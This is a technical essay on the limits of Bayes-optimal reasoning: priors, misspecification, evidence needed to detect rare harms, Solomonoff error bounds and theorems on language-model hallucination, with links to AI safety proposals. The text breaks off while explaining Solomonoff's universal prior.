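# The limits of Bayesian optimality: how an ideally rational reasoner can be wrong, and what follows for safety

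## What it means for a reasoner to be Bayes-optimal

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty. A reasoner who uses it assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses and revises those probabilities by a fixed formula, Bayes' rule, whenever new evidence arrives. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers use it as a practical tool. Philosophers and decision theorists also treat it as a model of how an ideally rational mind would learn.

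In that role, the method is said to be optimal, meaning that no other way of using the same evidence does better. The claim is true in a precise sense that is narrower than it sounds. A reasoner can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still end up far from the truth because it had too little evidence, its starting probabilities were poor, the hypotheses it considered did not include the true one, or its own choices kept it from learning more. This matters for AI safety because some proposals assume that a sufficiently rational system would reach the right conclusions about what people want or which actions are dangerous. To assess these proposals, we first need to define "optimal".

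### One coin

Take a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing heads. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the reasoner gives the hypotheses before seeing any tosses, and here it will be uniform, so that every bias counts as equally probable. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the data. For a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads, that is θ^h × (1−θ)^(n−h). Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood by prior and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

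P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior over the coin's possible biases has a single peak at 0.7, a mean of 8/12 (about 0.67) and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the bias is still quite uncertain.

To forecast the next toss, the reasoner averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. This average is called the *posterior predictive*. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h+1)/(n+2), which is known as Laplace's rule. This is equivalent to adding one head and one tail to the observed tosses and then taking the frequency. After two heads in two tosses, the rule gives 3/4, whereas the raw frequency gives 1. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) works through this example and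 notes that the Bayesian forecast beats the raw frequency when the coin is fair, but not for every unfair coin.

Ranking forecasts requires a *loss function*, which assigns a number to how bad an answer is, given the truth. Most of what follows needs only two. Squared error is (a−θ)², where a is the estimate and θ is the true bias. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is large when the forecaster was confident and wrong.

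### Best on average over the prior

A decision rule δ is a complete plan: for every possible data set y, it specifies an answer δ(y). The rule is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when the expectation runs over the reasoner's own prior, with data that each hypothesis would generate:

expected loss = ∫ Σ_y L(δ(y), θ) P(y | θ) P(θ) dθ

Finding the minimum looks like a lot of work. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 different orders, and the rule needs an answer for each. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a short proof that the problem falls apart into easy pieces. Since P(y | θ) P(θ) equals P(θ | y) P(y), the expected loss can be rearranged and then bounded:

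expected loss = Σ_y P(y) × [ ∫ L(δ(y), θ) P(θ | y) dθ ]

≥ Σ_y P(y) × min over a of [ ∫ L(a, θ) P(θ | y) dθ ]

The expression in square brackets is the posterior expected loss. A rule that minimises this loss separately for each data set attains the bound, so no rule can do better. The reasoner can therefore ignore the data sets it did not observe, compute the posterior for the one it did, and choose the answer with the lowest expected loss under that posterior.

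Under squared error, the Bayes-optimal estimate is the posterior mean, m. The posterior expected loss of an estimate a is (a−m)² plus the posterior variance, which doesn't depend on a, so the loss is smallest when a = m. With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, the Bayes estimate after h heads in 10 tosses is (h+1)/12.

At a true bias θ, the raw frequency h/10 has an expected squared error of θ(1−θ)/10. The Bayes estimate has an expected squared error of [10θ(1−θ) + (1−2θ)²]/144, where the second term is the error added by pulling the estimate towards one half. Over the uniform prior, these errors average 1/60 and 1/72 respectively, and no estimator has an average below 1/72. At particular biases, however, either estimate can have the lower error.

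| True bias | Bayes estimate, (h+1)/12 | Raw frequency, h/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0089 | 0.0048 |
| 0.2 | 0.0136 | 0.0160 |
| 0.5 | 0.0174 | 0.0250 |
| Average over the prior | 0.0139 (1/72) | 0.0167 (1/60) |

At a true bias of 0.05, the Bayes estimate has nearly twice the error of the raw frequency. The two imaginary tosses raise the estimate to 0.125 on average, two and a half times the true value. The error curves cross at biases of about 0.14 and 0.86, so the Bayes estimate has the larger error for a little over a quarter of the coins that the prior allows. The reasoner has made no mistake in those cases, because a Bayes-optimal estimate has the lowest error on average over the prior, but not necessarily on each coin.

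How reassuring the average is depends on where the prior came from. If a mint produces coins with uniformly distributed biases, someone who estimates the biases of thousands of them will do better with (h+1)/12, and can verify this. If there is only one coin, and the prior expresses only what the reasoner happened to believe beforehand, the average is taken mostly over coins that don't exist.

### What the defences of Bayesian reasoning establish

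Many people regard Bayesian reasoning as the standard of rationality partly because of a family of theorems that do not assume the prior describes a real random process, such as a mint producing coins with different biases.

The oldest arguments concern betting. Suppose a reasoner's probability for a claim is also the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. If she gives 0.6 to heads and 0.6 to tails, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.20, and she gets one dollar back however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey and explains that prices that break the axioms of probability always permit a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, with suitable restrictions on the bets, prices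 that obey the axioms never permit one.

That argument covers only beliefs at a single moment and doesn't justify Bayes' rule. Ian Hacking noticed this gap in 1967, as *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* recounts. A reasoner could respond to evidence by adopting any new set of coherent probabilities, and bets placed at the new prices alone could never guarantee her a loss. David Lewis closed part of the gap by considering bets placed at two different times.

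The coin shows how Lewis's strategy works. A reasoner has a uniform prior but plans to ignore the first toss, so that even after a head she will still give 1/2 to heads on the second. Her own prior implies 2/3. The bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

- $4 for a ticket that pays $12 if both tosses land heads;
- $4 for a ticket that pays $8 if the first toss lands tails;
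- $1 for a ticket that pays $2 if the first toss lands heads.

She has spent $9. If the first toss lands tails, she collects $8. If it lands heads, she collects $2, and the bookmaker buys back the $12 ticket for $6, which she now thinks is the right price. She loses $1 either way.

The trick works only if she has settled on the deviant plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a bookmaker has no guaranteed profit against a reasoner with no updating plan. A bigger limitation here is that these theorems show only how to avoid *sure* loss. Someone who is 99% confident that a fair coin will land heads, and who keeps all her other probabilities consistent with that, is immune to Dutch books but will still lose money steadily to anyone who knows the coin is fair.

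Abraham Wald's argument compares whole decision rules and doesn't rely on betting. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher at any value of the unknown parameter and lower at one or more. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved under weak conditions that for every decision rule, there is a rule that is Bayes-optimal for some prior and does at least as well at every value of the parameter. So a statistician who dislikes priors loses nothing, in principle, by considering only rules that are optimal for some prior.

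A rule can be Bayes-optimal for some prior and still perform badly. For example, a rule that ignores the tosses and always answers 0.7 is Bayes-optimal for a prior that puts all its probability on 0.7. No rule dominates it, because its error is zero when the true bias is 0.7, so it belongs to Wald's class. But when the true bias is 0.2, its squared error is 0.25 whether it has seen ten tosses or ten million. Rougier adds a point that people often miss: an admissible rule does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one. Some Bayes rule does at least as well as the inadmissible rule at every true bias, but it may not be the admissible rule being compared.

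Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, give the defence of Bayesian updating that is closest to the idea of seeking truth. Conditionalisation is the philosophers' word for updating by Bayes' rule. Greaves and Wallace score a reasoner's probabilities for accuracy and ask which updating plan she should expect to score best. The score must be strictly proper, which means that a reasoner, whatever her probabilities, expects them to score better than any alternative. Squared error and log loss both qualify. The evidence must also come from a known list of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which she will learn. Under these conditions, conditionalising is the only plan that maximises expected accuracy.

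However, this expectation is calculated from the reasoner's own prior. *Proof of Theorem 12*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on a closely related result, states that the guarantee holds "by the lights of" the agent's original probabilities. Two people with opposed priors can each prove that their own updating plan has the highest expected accuracy, and on any given coin one of them may do far worse than the other.

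Later work has both strengthened and qualified the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Briggs and Pettigrew proved in 2020 that if a reasoner's plan departs from Bayes' rule, some other pair of prior and plan has greater total accuracy than hers in every possible world. This version does not rely on expected accuracy and is a stronger argument against breaking the rule, but it does not help anyone choose between two reasoners who both follow it. Schoenfield showed in 2016 that when the propositions a reasoner might learn are not mutually exclusive and exhaustive, the best plan is to condition on the fact of having received the evidence, which can differ from conditioning on its content. Campbell-Moore and Salow found that a reasoner who is averse to risk, in a sense that expected-utility theory forbids,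 should plan to update by a different rule.

### Truth, posterior and approximation

These arguments all take a prior as given, and none tests it against the world. The *true distribution*, P*, is the process that generates the data. Pₙ is the exact posterior after n observations, together with the forecasts that follow from it. Q is what an actual system with limited computing power outputs when it tries to compute Pₙ. Bayes-optimality is a property of Pₙ. The gap between Q and Pₙ is *approximation error*, which more computing power can shrink. More computing power doesn't shrink the gap between Pₙ and P*, because Pₙ is already the exact answer given the prior, the hypotheses and the data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build a safety proposal on this distinction and accept that Pₙ itself can be mistaken.

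The usual measure of such gaps is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a hypothesis that assigns probability P_θ(x) to each outcome x, it is

D(P* ‖ P_θ) = Σ_x P*(x) × log [ P*(x) / P_θ(x) ]

or in words, the average log-likelihood advantage per observation of the true distribution over the hypothesis. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has a divergence of 0.32 bits from the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.8. That seems small, but it adds up: over 100 tosses the truth gains about 32 bits, which typically makes the data some four billion times more probable under "fair" than under "0.8".

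Bayes' rule can turn that lead into posterior probability only if "fair" is among the hypotheses. A set of hypotheses is *well-specified*, or realizable, if it contains the true distribution, and *misspecified* otherwise. The uniform prior over biases covers every possibility if the tosses are independent. But suppose a machine places the coin so that it alternates between heads and tails forever. Under every hypothesis in the set, the tosses are independent, so none of the hypotheses is true. The posterior concentrates more and more on a bias of one half, the forecast stays close to 50%, and the reasoner keeps losing about one bit per toss, even though the sequence is easy to predict.

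Modern neural networks let us measure these gaps separately, because training can produce close approximations to a known Bayesian answer. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Each training step draws a new coin from the prior, generates a sequence of tosses, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce its log loss on that sequence. The network's expected excess loss over the exact Bayesian forecaster is a KL divergence, which reaches zero only when the two make identical forecasts. A network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases therefore moves towards Laplace's rule without being programmed to. How close it gets depends on its size, its training data and how well the optimisation works.

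Large language models did not train on coins in this way, and they follow the Bayesian answer more loosely. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw up to 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and predicted the next one. Their forecasts usually moved in the direction of the evidence, more clearly in larger models. However, the benchmark scores them against (h+1)/(n+2), which is the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. A model with a prior that most coins are nearly fair would score badly even if it updated perfectly, so an error could come from the updating or from the prior.

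Theory offers some reassurance that small approximation errors do little harm on average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies learned predictors that imitate a Bayesian with a *universal prior*, which covers all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. It proves that the extra prediction error is at most proportional to the approximation error, on average over environments drawn from the prior. This is the same kind of average as in the coin table, so the error can be larger in a particular environment.

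In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences for which they could compute the exact Bayesian forecast. In one experiment, each symbol stood for a pair of hidden states that evolved independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian forecast was still 0.0378 bits per symbol away from the true probabilities, because the data left some uncertainty about how the sequence was generated. Two-layer transformers were 0.143 and 0.134 bits away in two runs, while eight-layer transformers with more training were about 0.040 bits away. The extra computation removed nearly all of the approximation error, but no predictor can get below 0.0378 bits on average over such sequences without more data or more prior knowledge.

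In another of their tests, none of the hypotheses was true. They trained transformers on 64-symbol sequences with a fixed code, then scrambled the symbols' labels so that, under the old code, the two hidden states no longer evolved independently, which no hypothesis in the training family allowed for. At the harder of two settings, after 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian forecast was 2.299 bits per symbol from the truth and the transformer's was 2.309. Feder and Urbanke had calculated beforehand that the Bayesian forecast's distance from the truth would level off at about 2.24 bits however long the sequence ran. Larger networks came closer to the exact Bayesian forecast, but that forecast would stay more than two bits per symbol from the truth. After 32 symbols, going from two layers to four cut the distance between the transformer and exact Bayes from 0.209 bits to 0.062.

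## How much finite evidence can correct

With finite data, the reasoner's forecasts can be badly wrong even if her hypotheses include the truth, her prior gives it positive probability, and she computes the posterior exactly. How wrong they are depends on how fast observations move probability from the false hypotheses to the true one.

### How fast the truth gains on a rival

To compare the truth with a single rival θ, write Bayes' rule for each and divide one by the other. The term P(data) cancels. If the observations are independent, taking logarithms turns the rest into a sum:

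log [P(truth | data) / P(θ | data)] = log [P(truth) / P(θ)] + Σᵢ log [P*(xᵢ) / P_θ(xᵢ)]

The left-hand side is the posterior log-odds. It starts at the prior log-odds, and each observation xᵢ adds one term. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that these terms are independent and that their average is the KL divergence of the truth from the rival. The log-odds therefore favor the truth in the long run, although any single observation can favor the rival.

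Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a reasoner gives this hypothesis a prior of 1/1000 and gives the rest to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Measured in nats (units of natural logarithm), each head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the log-odds of the true hypothesis and each tail subtracts 0.223, for an average gain of 0.02014 per toss. The prior log-odds are −ln 999 = −6.907, so reaching even odds takes about 343 tosses. After 100 tosses with exactly 60 heads, the reasoner still gives the true hypothesis a probability of less than 1%.

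The odds after a given number of tosses also depend on luck. The change in log odds from one toss has a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats, which grows to 3.7 nats over 343 tosses. The odds should be even on average by then, but in roughly one run in six they are still 40 to 1 or worse against the truth. She needs about 800 tosses for the truth to be ahead in 95% of runs.

The number of tosses needed depends on the logarithm of the prior, so lowering the prior to one in a million only doubles it, from 343 to 686. A closer rival increases it far more. With the original prior and a rival bias of 0.59 instead of 0.5, the true hypothesis needs about 33,000 tosses to catch up. This hardly matters for predicting the next toss, since 0.59 is nearly as good a forecast as 0.6. It matters when two hypotheses assign almost the same probabilities to the data that arrive but differ about something more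 important.

### Hazards that have not happened yet

Even after many harmless trials, a Bayesian reasoner can underestimate the risk of a rare harm. Suppose a reasoner with a uniform prior over the harm rate watches 998 trials of a machine, and all are harmless. Laplace's rule gives (0+1)/(998+2), or 1/1000, as the probability that the next trial causes harm. If the true rate is 1/500, the probability of 998 harmless trials is 0.998^998, or about 14%. So if 100 machines with that rate were each tested 998 times, about 14 would cause no harm, and the reasoner's estimate for each of those would be half the true risk.

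The full posterior gives more reason for caution than the single figure of 1/1000. It assigns a probability of about 14% to harm rates above 1/500 and implies a 50% chance of at least one harm in the next 1,000 trials. Someone who sees only the single figure can't tell that it averages over rates several times higher and rates close to zero.

That figure also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a second reasoner gives probability one half to the hypothesis that harm is impossible and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates. After the same 998 trials, she gives the uniform half a probability of 1/1000, and within that half the next trial has a 1/1000 chance of harm. Her estimate is therefore one in a million, a thousand times lower than the first reasoner's. Both priors cover the true rate of 1/500, and both reasoners updated correctly.

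The KL divergence is a poor guide here because it averages over observations the reasoner may not have made yet. If the true rate of harm is 1/500 and the rival hypothesis is "harm is impossible", the average gain per trial is infinite, because a single harm refutes the rival. But until a harm occurs, each trial moves the log-odds 0.002 nats in the rival's favour.

Under the uniform prior, she needs almost a million harmless trials before the probability of harm on the next trial falls to one in a million. To be 95% sure that the underlying rate is below one in a million, she needs about three million. For hazards that could occur only a few times in history, nobody can collect such a record, and the estimate has to come from other kinds of evidence, such as knowledge of how the machine works.

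### Theories that the data cannot separate

More trials of the same kind eventually help with rare hazards, but they don't help at all if two theories assign the same probability to everything the reasoner observes. Every term in the sum is then log 1, or zero, so the ratio of the theories' probabilities never changes from its prior value.

Under one theory, a valve never bursts. Under another, it holds up to 100 bar and bursts above that. If a reasoner gives the second theory a prior of 1/1000, a million tests below 100 bar would leave that probability unchanged. One test at 120 bar would show which theory is right, though it might also destroy the equipment. Similarly, a sensor's readings can't change the relative probability of two theories that predict the same readings but differ on whether the harm occurs.

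Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, built an extreme case for an agent that chooses its own actions. They took one model of the environment and constructed a second that matches it exactly while the agent follows a particular policy, but in which any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. If the agent never departs, both models assign identical probabilities to the data it sees, so its belief in the punishing model never changes. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases in their proof that the posterior settles on the truth by assuming that no two theories assign the same probabilities to all observations.

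### A ceiling on total error

Starting with a low probability on the truth can add only a limited amount to a reasoner's total log loss. Her probability for a sequence of observations is the average of the probabilities that her hypotheses assign to it, weighted by the prior. If the truth has prior weight w, that average is at least w times the probability that the truth assigns to the sequence. Her total log loss is the negative logarithm of the average, so it exceeds that of someone who knows the truth by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. With w = 1/1000, the limit is 6.9 nats.

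For yes-or-no outcomes, the squared error of a probability is at most half the KL divergence at that step, so the expected total squared error is at most ½ ln(1/w), or 3.45 in this case. The biased coin nearly reaches this bound. A forecast of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01 per toss, which adds up to 3.43 over 343 tosses.

Ray Solomonoff proved a version of this result in 1978 for the universal prior, which gives a computable truth a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The expected total squared error is then at most about 0.35K, even over an infinite sequence, so the errors must approach zero as the sequence continues. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats the theorem as the main justification for using Solomonoff's method on "long sequences of low complexity".

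The bound on total error is high when the truth is complex. Even a short program, of 1,000 bits, allows a total squared error of 347, enough for nearly 35,000 forecasts that are each ten percentage points off. Leike and Hutter make the same point about sequences with no randomness, where the universal predictor makes at most K errors, but if the shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors in the first m steps. A reasoner also can't work out how much error is still to come, because she doesn't know which program is the true one and, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes, K is incomputable.

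The ceiling also limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. Suppose the valve does burst above 100 bar. The reasoner makes a million correct forecasts at lower pressures, and then someone raises the pressure to 120. She gives the burst a probability of 1/1000 and loses ln 1000 = 6.9 nats, the most the ceiling allows, in one step. With the biased coin, she lost the same amount over hundreds of tosses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes convergence as rapid because, on a deterministic sequence, the universal predictor gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1 − 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. The step at which the valve bursts can be one of the exceptions.

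Finally, the theorem measures errors in forecasts regardless of their consequences, so an error about a coin toss counts as much as an equal error about a reactor. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* adds a limit on how many more wrong predictions the universal predictor makes than a predictor that knows the true distribution, but this limit also counts every mistake equally. A system could therefore stay within both limits and still make a mistake that causes irreversible harm.

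### Facts that appear only once

Researchers have calculated how many errors a shortage of evidence forces language models to make. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods these models sometimes produce, would occur even with error-free training data.

In their set-up, a model learns from n documents drawn independently from one source. Each document contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. The facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that no rule connects them. For example, knowing what a thousand people had for lunch last Tuesday doesn't reveal what the next person had. After training, the model generates statements without a prompt.

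The first step in the argument is to estimate how much the training data missed. If we remove one document from the collection at random, the chance that its fact appears in none of the others equals the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once. That share therefore estimates the probability that the next document from the source will contain a new fact. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

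Next comes calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt the idea to generated text: among all the statements that a model generates with a given probability, the average probability in real text must be the same. Such a model has to give unseen statements, taken together, roughly the probability that they have in real text. But it can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with probability of at least 99%:

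hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and the subject has many more possible falsehoods than facts. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate is no more than the share of facts seen once.

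The theorem covers every learning algorithm, including exact Bayesian inference. In this setup, the posterior predictive spreads the probability of a new fact evenly over all the unseen statements. No other forecast has a lower expected log loss, but a system that generates text by sampling from the posterior predictive will still state falsehoods at about the rate in the theorem.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They also found that deliberately making models less calibrated, by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, reduced hallucination.

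The main assumption is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala relax this assumption somewhat and concede that it may fail for facts that are even mildly systematic. They find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to articles that appear many times in its training data, and suggest that made-up references may come from limits on what a network can store. A statement counts as true in this framework if the source of the documents could have produced it, and as a hallucination if not, as Das and Srivastava (2026) note in *Innovation*.

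Under similar assumptions, Das and Srivastava show that any model that generates statements outside its training data will, with high probability, generate false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The risk depends on how much probability the model gives to such statements. More data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps generating them. Miao and Kearns's intervention fits this result, since it worked by moving probability back to facts the models had seen.

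Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They show that generating valid answers is at least as hard as a yes-or-no task: telling valid answers from errors in an even mixture of the two. A model's error rate is at least about twice its error rate on that task, less a term for miscalibration. For arbitrary facts, they assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With N training examples, the following again holds with probability of at least 99%:

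error rate ≥ (share of training examples whose question is answered only once) − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the example of birthdays, for which there are 364 wrong answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the paper predicts an error rate of at least 20% from a *base model*, one trained to predict text but not trained further. That figure is the limit for a very large number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 19% for a billion examples, but only about 8% for a million.

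Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model should be expected to be calibrated because training minimises log loss. If the model gave its high-probability answers too much or too little weight overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

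*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to applying calibration to generated answers at all. A model that is 70% confident in an answer should be right in 70% of such cases, but that doesn't mean it should give that answer 70% of the time, because it would be right more often if it always gave that answer. This is a good objection to applying the theorem to every system that answers questions. Sampling from the posterior predictive imitates the training text, but a reasoner who wants to avoid falsehoods has a different loss function and so a different best answer.

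Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Whether that reply is optimal depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds t. For a birthday missing from the data, that probability is 1/365, so even a small penalty makes "I don't know" the better reply. With no penalty, a guess is always worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

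A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reports a test from February 2026 on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each mistake lost one point. When the questions stated a penalty of three or nine points per mistake and the models answered without this check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

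A model that abstains on every input never hallucinates, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes, so the practical question is how many correct answers a model must give up to make fewer errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates this with simulated data for a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding the less confident answers required discarding 52% of the correct ones. A well-calibrated model's confidence indicates what share of its answers at that level are wrong, but not which ones.

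## Choosing the prior

Two reasoners watched the same 998 harmless trials and both updated correctly, but one put the risk of harm on the next trial at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million. Their estimates differed only because their priors did. Philosophers call the question of which priors are reasonable the *problem of the priors*. It matters most in cases like this one, where evidence is limited and a mistake could do serious harm.

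### What coherence leaves open

The axioms of probability and Bayes' rule don't settle even very simple predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* imagines a researcher who has seen 100 ravens, all black, and asks whether she should now expect the next one to be black. That depends on what she believed beforehand. Here are three coherent priors and the probabilities they lead to:

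- If she had a uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens, Laplace's rule gives 101/102.
- If she thought of each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin, the probability is 1/2, the same as before she saw any ravens.
- If she was sure that the area held 200 ravens, exactly 100 of them black, and that she would see each bird only once, the probability is zero.

The last prior is strange for ravens but correct for a pack of cards, where 26 red cards in a row guarantee that the next is black.

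Subjective Bayesians accept all three priors. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces this position to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, and describes it as the establishment view. The prior expresses the reasoner's assumptions about how the future resembles the past, and her conclusions are justified only relative to those assumptions. Many subjectivists add a rule called the Principal Principle: someone who knows the objective chance of an event should adopt that chance as her probability. The rule doesn't help with the ravens, because the reasoner doesn't know the chance.

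Objective Bayesians, among them Edwin Jaynes, Roger Rosenkrantz and Jon Williamson, also want the prior to be free from bias. In practice they usually apply the *principle of indifference*, spreading probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Hawthorne and colleagues argued in 2015 that the Principal Principle already implies indifference, which would make it inconsistent to accept the first and reject the second. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes this. A third group wants the prior to favour simple hypotheses.

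A subjectivist can correctly reply that people with different priors often come to agree after seeing the same evidence. This depends on conditions that need to be stated, and 998 trials were not enough to bring the two reasoners above into agreement.

### Equal probability over what?

The trouble with indifference is that a prior that is uniform over one quantity can be uneven over another. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz retells a well-known example from Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all side lengths are equally probable, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But the cubes have volumes of up to 8 cm³, and a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cm³, so if all volumes are equally probable, the answer is 1/8. If all face areas are equally probable, it is 1/4.

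Nothing in the description of the factory favours one of these answers. A reasoner who spreads her probability evenly over volume commits herself to an uneven distribution over side length, with sides between 1 and 2 cm seven times as probable as shorter ones. According to Schwarz, indifference applies to alternatives that are similar in some respect, and someone has to say which respect counts.

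The probabilities a uniform prior gives for a coin's bias also depend on which quantity the prior is uniform over. A uniform prior over the chance of heads, θ, gives probability 1/2 to θ being below 1/2, while a uniform prior over the chance of two heads in a row, θ², gives it probability 1/4.

### Jeffreys' rule and its limits

In 1946 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys published a rule that gives the same prior whichever quantity the reasoner starts from. It uses the *Fisher information*, I(θ), which measures how well a single observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. The prior density is proportional to its square root:

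P(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

If we describe the same hypotheses with another quantity, φ, the Fisher information becomes I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|. Any probability density is multiplied by the same factor when we relabel its variable, so both descriptions give the same prior.

For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the Fisher information is I(θ) = 1/[θ(1−θ)]. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to its square root, so it puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h+½)/(n+1). After 998 harmless trials, the same formula gives a 1/1998 risk of harm on the next trial, about half the 1/1000 given by Laplace's rule.

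But the rule makes the prior depend on the experiment, so it can give either of van Fraassen's two answers. Suppose one inspector will measure the factory's cubes with a ruler that has the same error at every length, and another will weigh them on a scale that has the same error at every weight. For the first inspector, the Fisher information is constant in the side length, so Jeffreys' rule gives a uniform prior over sides and a probability of 1/2. For the second, it is constant in the volume, so the rule gives a uniform prior over volumes and a probability of 1/8.

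The Jeffreys prior can give poor results when a problem has several unknowns. In *Overall Objective Priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) regard it as the best objective choice, by many criteria, for well-behaved problems with one unknown, but they know of no problem with several unknowns for which they would recommend it. One of their examples has 1,000 categories and three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, and these 500 added observations far outweigh the three real ones. The two observed categories together get a probability of only 4/503, or 0.8%. Adding a thousandth of an observation to each category instead gives category 240 a probability of about 50% and category 876 about 25%.

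In another example, more data makes the reasoner surer of a wrong answer. She measures many unrelated quantities once each, with an error variance of one, and gives each a flat prior, which is also the Jeffreys prior here. Her estimates of the individual quantities are sensible, but she overestimates the average of their squares. Measurement error raises the average squared measurement by one, and her posterior uncertainty adds one more, so as the number of quantities grows, her posterior concentrates on the true average plus two. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide bell curve changes almost nothing. Berger and colleagues conclude that a good objective prior usually depends on which quantity the reasoner wants to know. A general-purpose predictor has no such quantity specified in advance.

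### Shorter programs get more weight

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 avoids the choice between sides and volumes by working with programs. The construction of the universal prior goes as follows:

1. Write all the data as a string of zeros and ones, x.
2. Choose a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and feed it programs written in binary.
3. Pick the program's bits by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of length L then comes up with probability 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight.
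4. Add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. To avoid double counting, leave out any program that merely adds bits to one that already produces x. The total, M(x), is the prior probability of the data.
5. To forecast the next symbol, divide. The probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

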